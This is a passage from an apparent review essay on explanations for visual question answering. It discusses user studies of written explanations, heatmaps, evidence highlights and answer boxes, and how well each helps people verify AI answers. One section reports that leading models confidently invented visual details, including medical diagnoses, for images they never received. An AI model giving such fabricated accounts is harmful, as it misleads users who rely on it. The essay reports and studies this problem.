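Sieker and colleagues conclude that explanations make a system seem more competent regardless of how well it performs. Their ratings support this only for the grayscale items. When the systems received color images and answered correctly, the average competence rating fell from 4.48 to 4.29 with explanations. Most of the drop came from Park and colleagues' system, whose rating fell from 4.50 to 3.71, while the average for the other systems hardly changed. Ratings near the top of the scale also had little room to rise.

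The statistical tests treat each person's ratings as independent, which makes the p-values too small. The rise for color would probably still be statistically significant after correcting for this. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2 and two ratings from the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the rise of 0.46 would have a margin of error of about 0.22.

Participants marked about nine in ten of the grayscale answers as wrong, whether or not they saw explanations. Those who saw explanations also noticed that they didn't fit the pictures, giving them a median rating of 1 out of 5 for consistency with the image. They still gave the systems more credit than people who saw only the wrong answers. Bad explanations don't always have this effect. Baer and colleagues cite some studies in which incorrect explanations raised trust and others in which nonsensical ones lowered it.

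A standard automatic score was even worse at revealing that the system had lost its color input. The score measures how similar an explanation is to one that a person wrote. It barely changed, falling between 0.71 and 0.76 with color images and between 0.70 and 0.74 with grayscale ones.

The experiment measured opinions and gave participants no decision to make. An average competence rating of 2.05 is still low, and a group that averages 2.05 may trust the system no more than one that averages 1.71. Participants also saw a mixture of systems, datasets and color conditions, all attributed to one AI system. The experimenters mixed them so that participants wouldn't get used to one kind of answer, but this also kept participants from learning about one system over time. The workers who learned most in the 2018 study saw one system throughout and got feedback on every practice item.

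### Newer models and invented details

The systems in this experiment learned to imitate explanations written by people or built from templates, and two of them used a language model from 2019. Newer models are far more capable, but they can also describe images they never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked several leading models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time, and most did so at least 90% of the time when given the extra instructions that developers often use in evaluations.

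The details included license plate numbers and medical findings. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from skin photographs and other medical images that were missing, it often named a serious disease. On six standard tests, four models kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy without the images, although guessing on multiple-choice questions would earn some of that score. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions the models wrote with and without an image.

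Describing a missing image resembles calling the trees green in the grayscale photograph, but it doesn't show that a 2025 model would make the second mistake. A missing image is a more extreme fault than missing color, and a model might detect that a photograph is gray. Asadi and colleagues also didn't test whether people could tell the invented descriptions from real ones.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) showed 240 people photographs and specifications of used cars, along with advice from a newer model, GPT-5.1, and asked whether the cars' prices were reasonable. They chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also saw the model's written reasons.

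People with explanations followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for people without them. They rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overall accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, mostly because people followed correct advice more often. But even the most accurate group, at 66.9%, would have done better by always accepting the advice. The experimenters found no evidence that the explanations helped people tell correct from wrong advice.

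### Text and maps compared directly

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared written explanations with saliency maps in the same experiment. The participants, 85 doctors and medical students, judged whether chest X-rays showed a finding that an AI had suggested, such as pneumonia. Each participant judged 20 cases in each of four conditions: no explanation, a Grad-CAM map, a written explanation, and both. The AI was right in 70% of cases. Like Park and colleagues' system, it wrote the explanation after choosing its answer.

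Across all cases, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. When the AI was wrong, people with text alone were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than people with maps alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than people with both. Text made people more willing to agree with the AI in general, which they did 67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

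People nevertheless liked the text most and the maps least. They also thought the AI with maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the experimenters had made all four AIs equally accurate. People may have avoided accepting some of the wrong answers because they had a low opinion of the maps.

Three radiologists had rated how much correct medical information each explanation contained. When the AI gave good explanations for right answers and poor ones for wrong answers, people with both a map and text were 6.3 points more accurate than people with no explanation. But explanations did harm when their quality didn't match the correctness of the answer, for example when the AI gave mostly correct information in support of a wrong diagnosis. A clinician can't know in advance which kind of case they have, so the result is not a reason to expect better decisions overall.

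This comparison is stronger than most comparisons of VQA aids because every participant tried every condition in random order, and the analysis accounted for differences between people and between images. However, the AI suggested medical findings rather than answering open questions, and the result may depend on the quality of its text and maps.

### Scores for the quality of an explanation

In *Believing without Seeing*, He and colleagues scored written explanations on two qualities. They developed the scores for users who can't see the image, such as a blind person asking about a photograph.

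The first, visual fidelity, measures whether the explanation is true to the image. GPT-4o turns the visual details in the explanation into yes/no questions, such as whether there is a clock on the building. It then answers each question using the image. The score is the share of answers that are "yes".

The second, contrastiveness, measures whether the explanation supports the chosen answer more than its rivals. The method hides any mention of the possible answers in the explanation, and another program estimates how strongly the remaining text implies each one. If $P(a_j)$ is that estimate for answer $a_j$ and $a_0$ is the chosen answer, the score is

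$$\frac{P(a_0)}{\sum_j P(a_j)}$$

In one of He and colleagues' examples, a model had to choose whether a photograph showed morning, noon, afternoon or dawn. It wrongly chose noon, explaining that there was a clock on the building and that the shadows suggested the sun was at its peak. The fidelity score was 0.50 because the detail about the shadows was wrong. The model also never mentioned the time on the clock. Its explanation implied "noon" with a probability of 0.98 and "afternoon" with a probability of 0.72, while the other two were close to zero, so the contrastiveness score was about 0.98 / 1.71, or 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.29, which is low enough to clearly warn a user about an explanation that sounds reasonable.

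He and colleagues used 100 multiple-choice questions in their user study, half of which the model LLaVA-1.5 had answered correctly. People judged the model's answers without seeing the images. The last column of the table is derived from the acceptance and error rates that He and colleagues report.

| Shown with the explanation | Accuracy | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Right answers accepted |
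|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% | 78.7% |
| Random score | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% | 69.3% |
| Visual fidelity | 62.9% | 58.7% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Contrastiveness | 64.1% | 56.7% | 8.7% | 84.7% |
| Both scores | 66.4% | 48.7% | 11.3% | 81.3% |
| Product of the two | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% | 81.3% |

Over-reliance here is the share of wrong answers people accepted, and under-reliance is the share of right answers they rejected. Accuracy leaves out "unsure" responses.

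Over-reliance alone is a poor measure of success. The random scores contained no information, yet they reduced it by 10 points, about two thirds as much as the product score did. People became more suspicious and also accepted fewer right answers. The gap between the share of right answers people accepted and the share of wrong answers they accepted was about 18 points with the explanation alone, about 19 with a random score, and 36 with the product score.

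The 11.1-point gain in accuracy may be a little high. Two other groups saw the same product score under different labels and were right 67.5% and 68.5% of the time. Across the three groups, the gain seems to be about 10 points, which is still large.

Participants did better when they saw visual fidelity as a list of details that the checker had or had not confirmed than when they saw it as a numeric score. Their accuracy was 68.6% with the list and 62.9% with the score, and they accepted 45.3% of wrong answers with the list and 58.7% with the score. On a second set of questions, which blind people had asked about their own photographs, accuracy was 59.4% with the explanation alone, 64.7% with the fidelity score and 69.1% with the list. A list of rival answers that the explanation also supported was less helpful than the contrastiveness score, with accuracy of 61.3% and 64.1% respectively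 on the multiple-choice questions.

### What the scores add

He and colleagues ran another study in which people first saw only the question and answer, then the explanation, and then a score or description. In the seven groups that judged LLaVA-1.5's multiple-choice answers, the explanations made people much more willing to decide but only slightly more accurate. People were willing to decide in about 29% of cases before they saw the explanation and 76% afterwards, while the share of their decisions that were correct rose from about 59% to 61%. The scores and descriptions then raised accuracy only to about 63%, perhaps because many people had already made up their minds. He and colleagues didn't test the product score in this study.

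A fluent explanation comes with no outside check on its details. A reader who can't see the building can't tell that the explanation describes the shadows wrongly, and may not notice that it leaves out the time on the clock. The fidelity score provides a check for wrong details, and the contrastiveness score can reveal missing ones.

An attention map makes no claim about the hydrant's color that a checker could test, and it looks much the same whether the answer is "red" or "yellow". A sentence that mentioned only "a hydrant on the sidewalk" would have the same weaknesses, and its contrastiveness score would be about 0.5 if red and yellow were the only possible answers. But a sentence can include the color, which a person or program can then check.

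Much of the benefit probably comes from the second model. On the full set of 500 multiple-choice questions, LLaVA-1.5 answered 69.6% correctly and GPT-4o answered 91.0%. When GPT-4o checks LLaVA-1.5's explanation, it adds its own information from the image. A user with access to both models might do better by asking GPT-4o the original question, but He and colleagues didn't test this. Smaller models could also do the checking. With one of them, Qwen2.5-VL, the average fidelity score was 25 points higher for LLaVA-1.5's right answers than for its wrong ones, compared with 18 points higher with GPT-4o.

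The checks were fairly reliable. Experts who reviewed 210 of GPT-4o's questions found that about 95% were about details in the explanation, and that about 95% of its answers were correct. Contrastiveness is harder to judge, and two experts agreed only moderately about it. Scoring it also requires a list of rival answers, which an ordinary open question doesn't have. When He and colleagues had GPT-4o invent the rivals, the score separated right from wrong answers less well.

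The model's own confidence may be an easier way to obtain a warning about wrong answers. On the multiple-choice questions, LLaVA-1.5's average confidence was 25 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The product score had a larger gap, 32 points, but was less well calibrated. On a harder set of questions from many academic subjects, the gaps were only 6 points for confidence and 9 for the product score, so neither was a strong guide. In the study by He and colleagues, people weren't shown the model's confidence, so it is unclear how much the explanation scores would add to it.

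## Highlighted evidence that lets a person check the answer

Suppose someone asks a system for the total on an invoice, and it answers "$262.05" and draws a box around the line "Total due: $262.05". The person can read the line and see that the answer is right. If they instead ask what kind of truck a photograph shows, the system might answer "pickup" and put a heatmap over the truck. The map could look the same if the answer were "dump truck". In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions for VQA*, the maps covered the relevant region about equally well for right and wrong answers. The person still has to look at the truck and decide, which they could have done without the map.

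In one large experiment with factual questions, people who got a readable piece of evidence accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. A 2026 system draws boxes around answers in document images, but its user evaluation had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the boxes helped.

### The cost of checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the AI's answer. Its standard for success is that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

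Their main example is a maze in which the AI has to say whether any route leads from the entrance to the exit. Finding a route can take a long search, but if the AI answers "yes" and draws one, the person can confirm the answer just by following the line and seeing that it crosses no walls. If the line does cross a wall, the AI's explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have another route, so the person has to search for one.

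A little arithmetic shows when this saves time. Suppose it takes $s$ seconds to work out an answer unaided and $c$ seconds to check one, and the AI is right with probability $p$. Someone who checks every answer, and works it out themselves when the check fails, spends on average

$$c + (1-p)\,s$$

seconds, which is less than $s$ whenever $c$ is less than $ps$. If finding the total on a long invoice takes 60 seconds, reading a boxed line takes 5, and the AI is right 80% of the time, the average is 5 + 0.2 × 60, or 17 seconds. With the truck there is nothing to save. Most people recognize a pickup in about a second, and for someone who doesn't know the difference between the two kinds of truck, the heatmap doesn't supply it. A highlight is useful when the hard part is finding the evidence, and much less so when the hard part is interpreting it.

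Checking the AI's answers can also raise accuracy, even when the AI is usually wrong. Suppose the AI is right with probability $p$, and a person can always tell whether its answer is right. If they use their own judgment when the AI is wrong, and that judgment is right with probability $h$ regardless of whether the AI is right, their overall accuracy is $p + (1-p)h$. In an example from Fok and Weld, an AI that is right only 10% of the time raises one person's accuracy from 80% to 82% and another's from 50% to 55%.

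Fok and Weld give two reasons why other explanations usually fail. The AI can be wrong for a reason that seems sensible, so the explanation doesn't expose the mistake. It can also be right but give a bad explanation, and then the person may reject the right answer or, at best, has to solve the problem from scratch. For a single decision, they consider faithfulness less important than verifiability. A drawn route, for example, is just as easy to follow if the AI found it after choosing its answer.

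They support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In all five cases where they think the explanation let people verify the answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 cases, the team did not beat both. In the remaining three it did, but the person needed only the AI's answer and confidence, not an explanation.

There is reason to be wary of such a clean split, because Fok and Weld knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. One of the five successes is also in doubt. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which Fok and Weld both co-wrote, lists the same quiz study among those in which the AI would have done better alone. A fairer test would vary how much effort checking takes while keeping the evidence the same, and one of the experiments on text comes close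 to this.

### Highlights that don't settle the question

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks. In two, they judged whether a review of a beer or a book was mostly positive or negative. In the third, they answered multiple-choice questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which require logical reasoning. The AI was 84% accurate on the reviews and 65% accurate on the LSAT questions, about the same as the workers, which left room for each to correct the other.

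Everyone in the AI groups saw the AI's answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words or phrases that either a program or one of the researchers had picked. For the LSAT, it was a written argument of at most two sentences. About 100 people completed each condition.

None of the explanations made people significantly more accurate than seeing only the AI's answer and confidence. On beer reviews, people averaged 82% without the AI, 89% with its answer and confidence, and 88% when the words that most influenced the answer were also highlighted. Based on the spread of individual scores, the difference between the last two has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the highlights are very unlikely to have added more than a point. Few of the null results on attention maps are this precise.

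The average combines two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. They had become more willing to accept its advice in general. Also highlighting evidence for the opposite answer, whether always or only when the AI was unsure, didn't significantly raise overall accuracy either.

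The result for reviews fits the verifiability argument well. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. If the AI highlights the opening and answers "positive", the highlighted words are positive, but the reader can't tell whether they represent the reviewer's opinion without reading the rest, which means doing the whole task. About three in ten of the people who mentioned using the highlights said they helped them read faster, so the highlights may have had some benefit that accuracy doesn't measure.

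Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its highlights did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes were easy to spot, so participants may have learned to rely on the AI less.

The LSAT result is harder to reconcile with the theory. These questions have one right answer, and a careful reader can in principle test an argument for it, yet Fok and Weld classify the explanations as not allowing verification. One defense is that the experimenters also wrote a convincing argument for every wrong option, so telling a good argument from a bad one took as much work as answering the question. This is probably true, but it shows how easy it is to explain away a failure of the theory after the fact unless someone measures how much work checking takes.

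### Evidence people can read or hear

*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) tested evidence that could show whether an answer was right. The system answered factual questions that people had typed into Google. It found a passage in Wikipedia and took a short answer from it. Each of 525 crowd workers judged 40 answers, half of them right. They earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one.

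Some workers heard the answers, as they would from a voice assistant, and others read them on a screen. The evidence was the sentence that contained the answer, the whole passage of about 100 words, or a one-sentence summary that the researchers wrote. Workers who got evidence also got the system's confidence and the title of the article.

| Given with the answer | Accuracy, spoken | Accuracy, displayed |
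|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.2% | – |
| Confidence | 68.1% | – |
| Confidence and summary | 71.3% | – |
| Confidence and sentence | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Confidence and passage | 70.4% | 77.6% |

The spoken sentence raised accuracy by 7.5 points over confidence alone (p < 0.01), and the statistical model allowed for differences between workers and between questions. People accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones. They accepted 40% of wrong answers with confidence alone, 34% with the spoken sentence, and 30% with the displayed passage. Because half of the answers were right, the accuracies imply that acceptance of right answers rose from about 76% to about 85% with either the sentence or the passage. In Bansal and colleagues' study, by contrast, explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether it was right or wrong.

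The comparison between speech and text is the best evidence that the effort of checking matters. People were 7.2 points more accurate when they read the passage than when they heard the same words (p < 0.01). The spoken version took 30 to 40 seconds, and listeners couldn't skim or go back. Nearly 65% of listeners thought the responses were too long, while over 85% of readers thought the length was right. The spoken passage wasn't significantly better than confidence alone, although it contained everything in the single sentence, which helped more. The summary, which was as short as the sentence but contained more information, wasn't significantly better than confidence alone either.

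Two features of the design favored the evidence. González and colleagues removed questions that the system answered correctly but with a passage that didn't justify the answer. In ordinary use, such questions would lead people to reject correct answers. The researchers also tested confidence alone only in speech, so it is unknown how much more displayed evidence helps than displayed confidence.

Another experiment suggests that extra markings help only a little when people already have the evidence. In *QED* (2020), raters judged an answer highlighted in a passage, and some also saw markings that linked the wording of the question to the wording of the passage. González and colleagues describe the improvement as marginal. All the raters could read the passage, so the markings saved them less work. A heatmap on an everyday photograph is similar, because the viewer can already see the evidence.

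People also accepted evidence without checking it carefully. When asked who the patron saint of adoptive parents is, the system answered Saint Anthony of Padua with 37% confidence. Its evidence was a sentence about his birth name and religious order that didn't mention adoption. Such plausible but irrelevant evidence accounted for 60 to 65% of the errors people made with explanations. Another 30 to 35% came from evidence that shared words with the question. When asked how many teams are in baseball's National League, the system answered 30. Its evidence was a sentence stating that 30 teams play in the National League and the American League, with 15 in each. Many people accepted 30, even though the correct answer was at the end of the sentence.

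People may not use evidence even when it could settle the question. Participants still failed to catch 30% of the wrong answers that were shown with passages, even though each one they missed lost them money.

### Experts and novices at a quiz

Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) found in *What can AI do for me?* that checking also takes knowledge. They used a quiz game called Quizbowl, in which players get a question one word at a time, with the hardest clues first, and can interrupt as soon as they think they know the answer. Players gain by answering early, but rash guesses are risky because a right answer earns ten points and a wrong one loses five.

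The computer partner searched Wikipedia and old quiz questions for the text most similar to the clues so far, and offered the subject of that text as its guess. Players could see up to three aids: a list of the computer's ten best guesses with scores, extracts from the matching text, and highlights on the words shared by the question and the text. The experimenters switched each aid on or off at random, which gave eight combinations, and every player saw a mixture of them.

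After removing players who answered very few questions, Feng and Boyd-Graber were left with 30 quiz enthusiasts, who answered 1,983 questions, and 30 crowd workers, who answered 600. The enthusiasts competed against one another, while the crowd workers played alone with the computer.

Highlights helped the experts most and extracts helped the novices most. Experts, but not novices, gained something extra from having both, perhaps because they could compare the matching words at a glance. One question was about an essay whose author had refused to pay a poll tax. Three experts saw an extract about Thoreau's refusal to pay his, and all three correctly answered "Civil Disobedience" before the question was half over. No expert without the extract got it right until 72% of the way through.

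Without aids, novices waited much longer than experts before answering. With aids, they interrupted at about the same point as experts but were less accurate. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the computer too much because they couldn't tell its useful suggestions from its misleading ones. An expert who reads that two rivers feed a third may know at once whether this fits the Congo, while a novice can see that the words match but has to trust the computer for the rest.

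Even experts could misread good evidence. When the computer correctly guessed Copernicus, three experts rejected the guess after seeing an extract saying that the preface to his book "was not actually by him". The question was about the author of the book, so the extract supported the guess, but the word "not" apparently misled them under time pressure.

This study supports the verifiability argument less strongly than Fok and Weld's table suggests. Switching on the panel of extracts also shows players the computer's top guess, so some of the benefit may have come from the guess alone. The experiment also mixes accuracy with speed, which can move in opposite directions, as they did for the novices.

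### Boxes around answers in documents

Document images are the part of VQA where a highlight can most resemble a sentence from Wikipedia, since the answer is often printed on the page. Indrehus, Duric and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions*, built a system, CoExVQA, that has to choose a region of the page before it can answer. It works as follows:

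1. An image encoder takes the page and the question and describes the page as a grid of patches, 512 in the main version.
2. One part of the system gives every patch a score between 0 and 1 for its relevance to the question. These scores make up the question heatmap.
3. The heatmap adjusts the descriptions of the patches, and another part of the system uses them to predict a box around the answer.
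4. The system crops the page to that box and enlarges the crop.
5. It encodes the crop from scratch and writes its answer from the crop and the question alone.

Here the final step gets no pixels from outside the box, whereas an ordinary attention map leaves the rest of the image available to later layers. If the question is "What is the name of the University?" and the box contains "Vanderbilt University", the user knows which part of the page the answer came from. The question heatmap constrains the answer less. Erasing the part of it that matched the expected relevant region lowered the share of exactly correct answers on one dataset only from 33.5% to 28.1%.

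The box's location is closely tied to whether the answer is right. On that dataset, boxes covered on average 70% of the true answer region when the answer was right or nearly so, and 13% when it was wrong. The gap is far larger than the one the 2021 study found for attention maps. It follows from the design, because a system can rarely copy an answer it has no access to.

A person can also use the box when it is in the right place but the answer is wrong. In one example, the question was how much an organization had spent on publications in 1987. The system boxed the right figure, 10,596, but misread it as 10,646. Anyone who compares the answer with the printed number can correct it.

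Other mistakes are harder to catch. When one question asked for a name, the system boxed part of a title about a consumer test of Virginia Slims cigarettes. Its answer matched the boxed text, but the right answer was "Philip Morris U.S.A." at the top of the page. A box around a number on an invoice also needs to include the label to show whether the number is the total or a subtotal. The best version of CoExVQA on this dataset drew boxes that averaged about 20 times the size of the answer but under 3% of the page, so they often had room for some context.

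### What the user evaluation can show

Indrehus and colleagues tested the explanations on 17 people, 11 of them students. In one part, each person saw six documents, each with a question, the system's answer, the heatmap and the box, and judged whether the answer was right. Four of the answers were right and two were wrong. People correctly identified 88% of the right answers and 91% of the wrong ones.

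In another part, they saw six more documents with the heatmap and box but without the system's answer, and tried to answer the questions themselves. They answered correctly 88% of the time on the four questions the system had got right and 15% of the time on the two it had got wrong.

These scores are high compared with those in the attention-map experiments, but nobody in the study worked without explanations. The participants could see the documents, and many people could find a university's name on a letterhead without a box. They might have judged 90% of the answers correctly with no explanation, or 60%. The evaluation therefore shows that people can do this task with the boxes, but not how much the boxes helped. Each part also included only two wrong answers. The 91% comes from 34 judgments, but if those two mistakes happened to be obvious, adding participants would not have made the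 figure more representative.

Indrehus and colleagues take the 15% as a sign that bad explanations don't create false confidence, and people did report less confidence on those questions (3.35 out of 7, compared with 6.4). But participants could see the page as well as the box, so if the answer was printed elsewhere on the page, a misplaced box may have kept them from looking for it. They may also have followed the instruction to rely on the explanations, or the two questions may have been hard. A group that saw the same pages without boxes would have distinguished these possibilities.

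The ratings suggest that the box was more useful than the heatmap. On a 7-point scale, people gave 6 to the statement that the box helped them verify the answer and 3.71 to the statement that the heatmap matched where they would have looked. They also said they would double-check answers even when the evidence looked strong. However, participants in González and colleagues' study had money at stake and still accepted many wrong answers that came with irrelevant evidence.

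A better test would give people the same pages and answers with a correct box, a misplaced box or no box, and record their time as well as their accuracy. The box may make no difference on a one-page letter, but on a dense financial table it could spare people most of the search, which might reduce their time without changing their accuracy.

The boxes also come with lower accuracy. On the larger of two datasets, CoExVQA got 61% of answers exactly right, compared with 80% for a standard model of the same family. The standard model used eight times as many patches, which may account for part of the gap. Using the earlier invoice figures, a person who checks every boxed answer would spend an average of about 5 + 0.39 × 60, or 28 seconds, per invoice. Accepting the standard model's answers unchecked would take almost no time, but about one in five would be wrong. Checking them without a box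 would take about as long as finding the total unaided.

If Fok and Weld are right that faithfulness matters little for a single decision, a designer may be able to use the more accurate model and still highlight evidence. A program could search the page for the text of the model's answer and draw a box there. Indrehus and colleagues used this kind of matching to make training boxes, and 86% of the 200 they inspected were correct. Such a box wouldn't show how the model reached its answer, but the person could still read the line and check for the word "Total".
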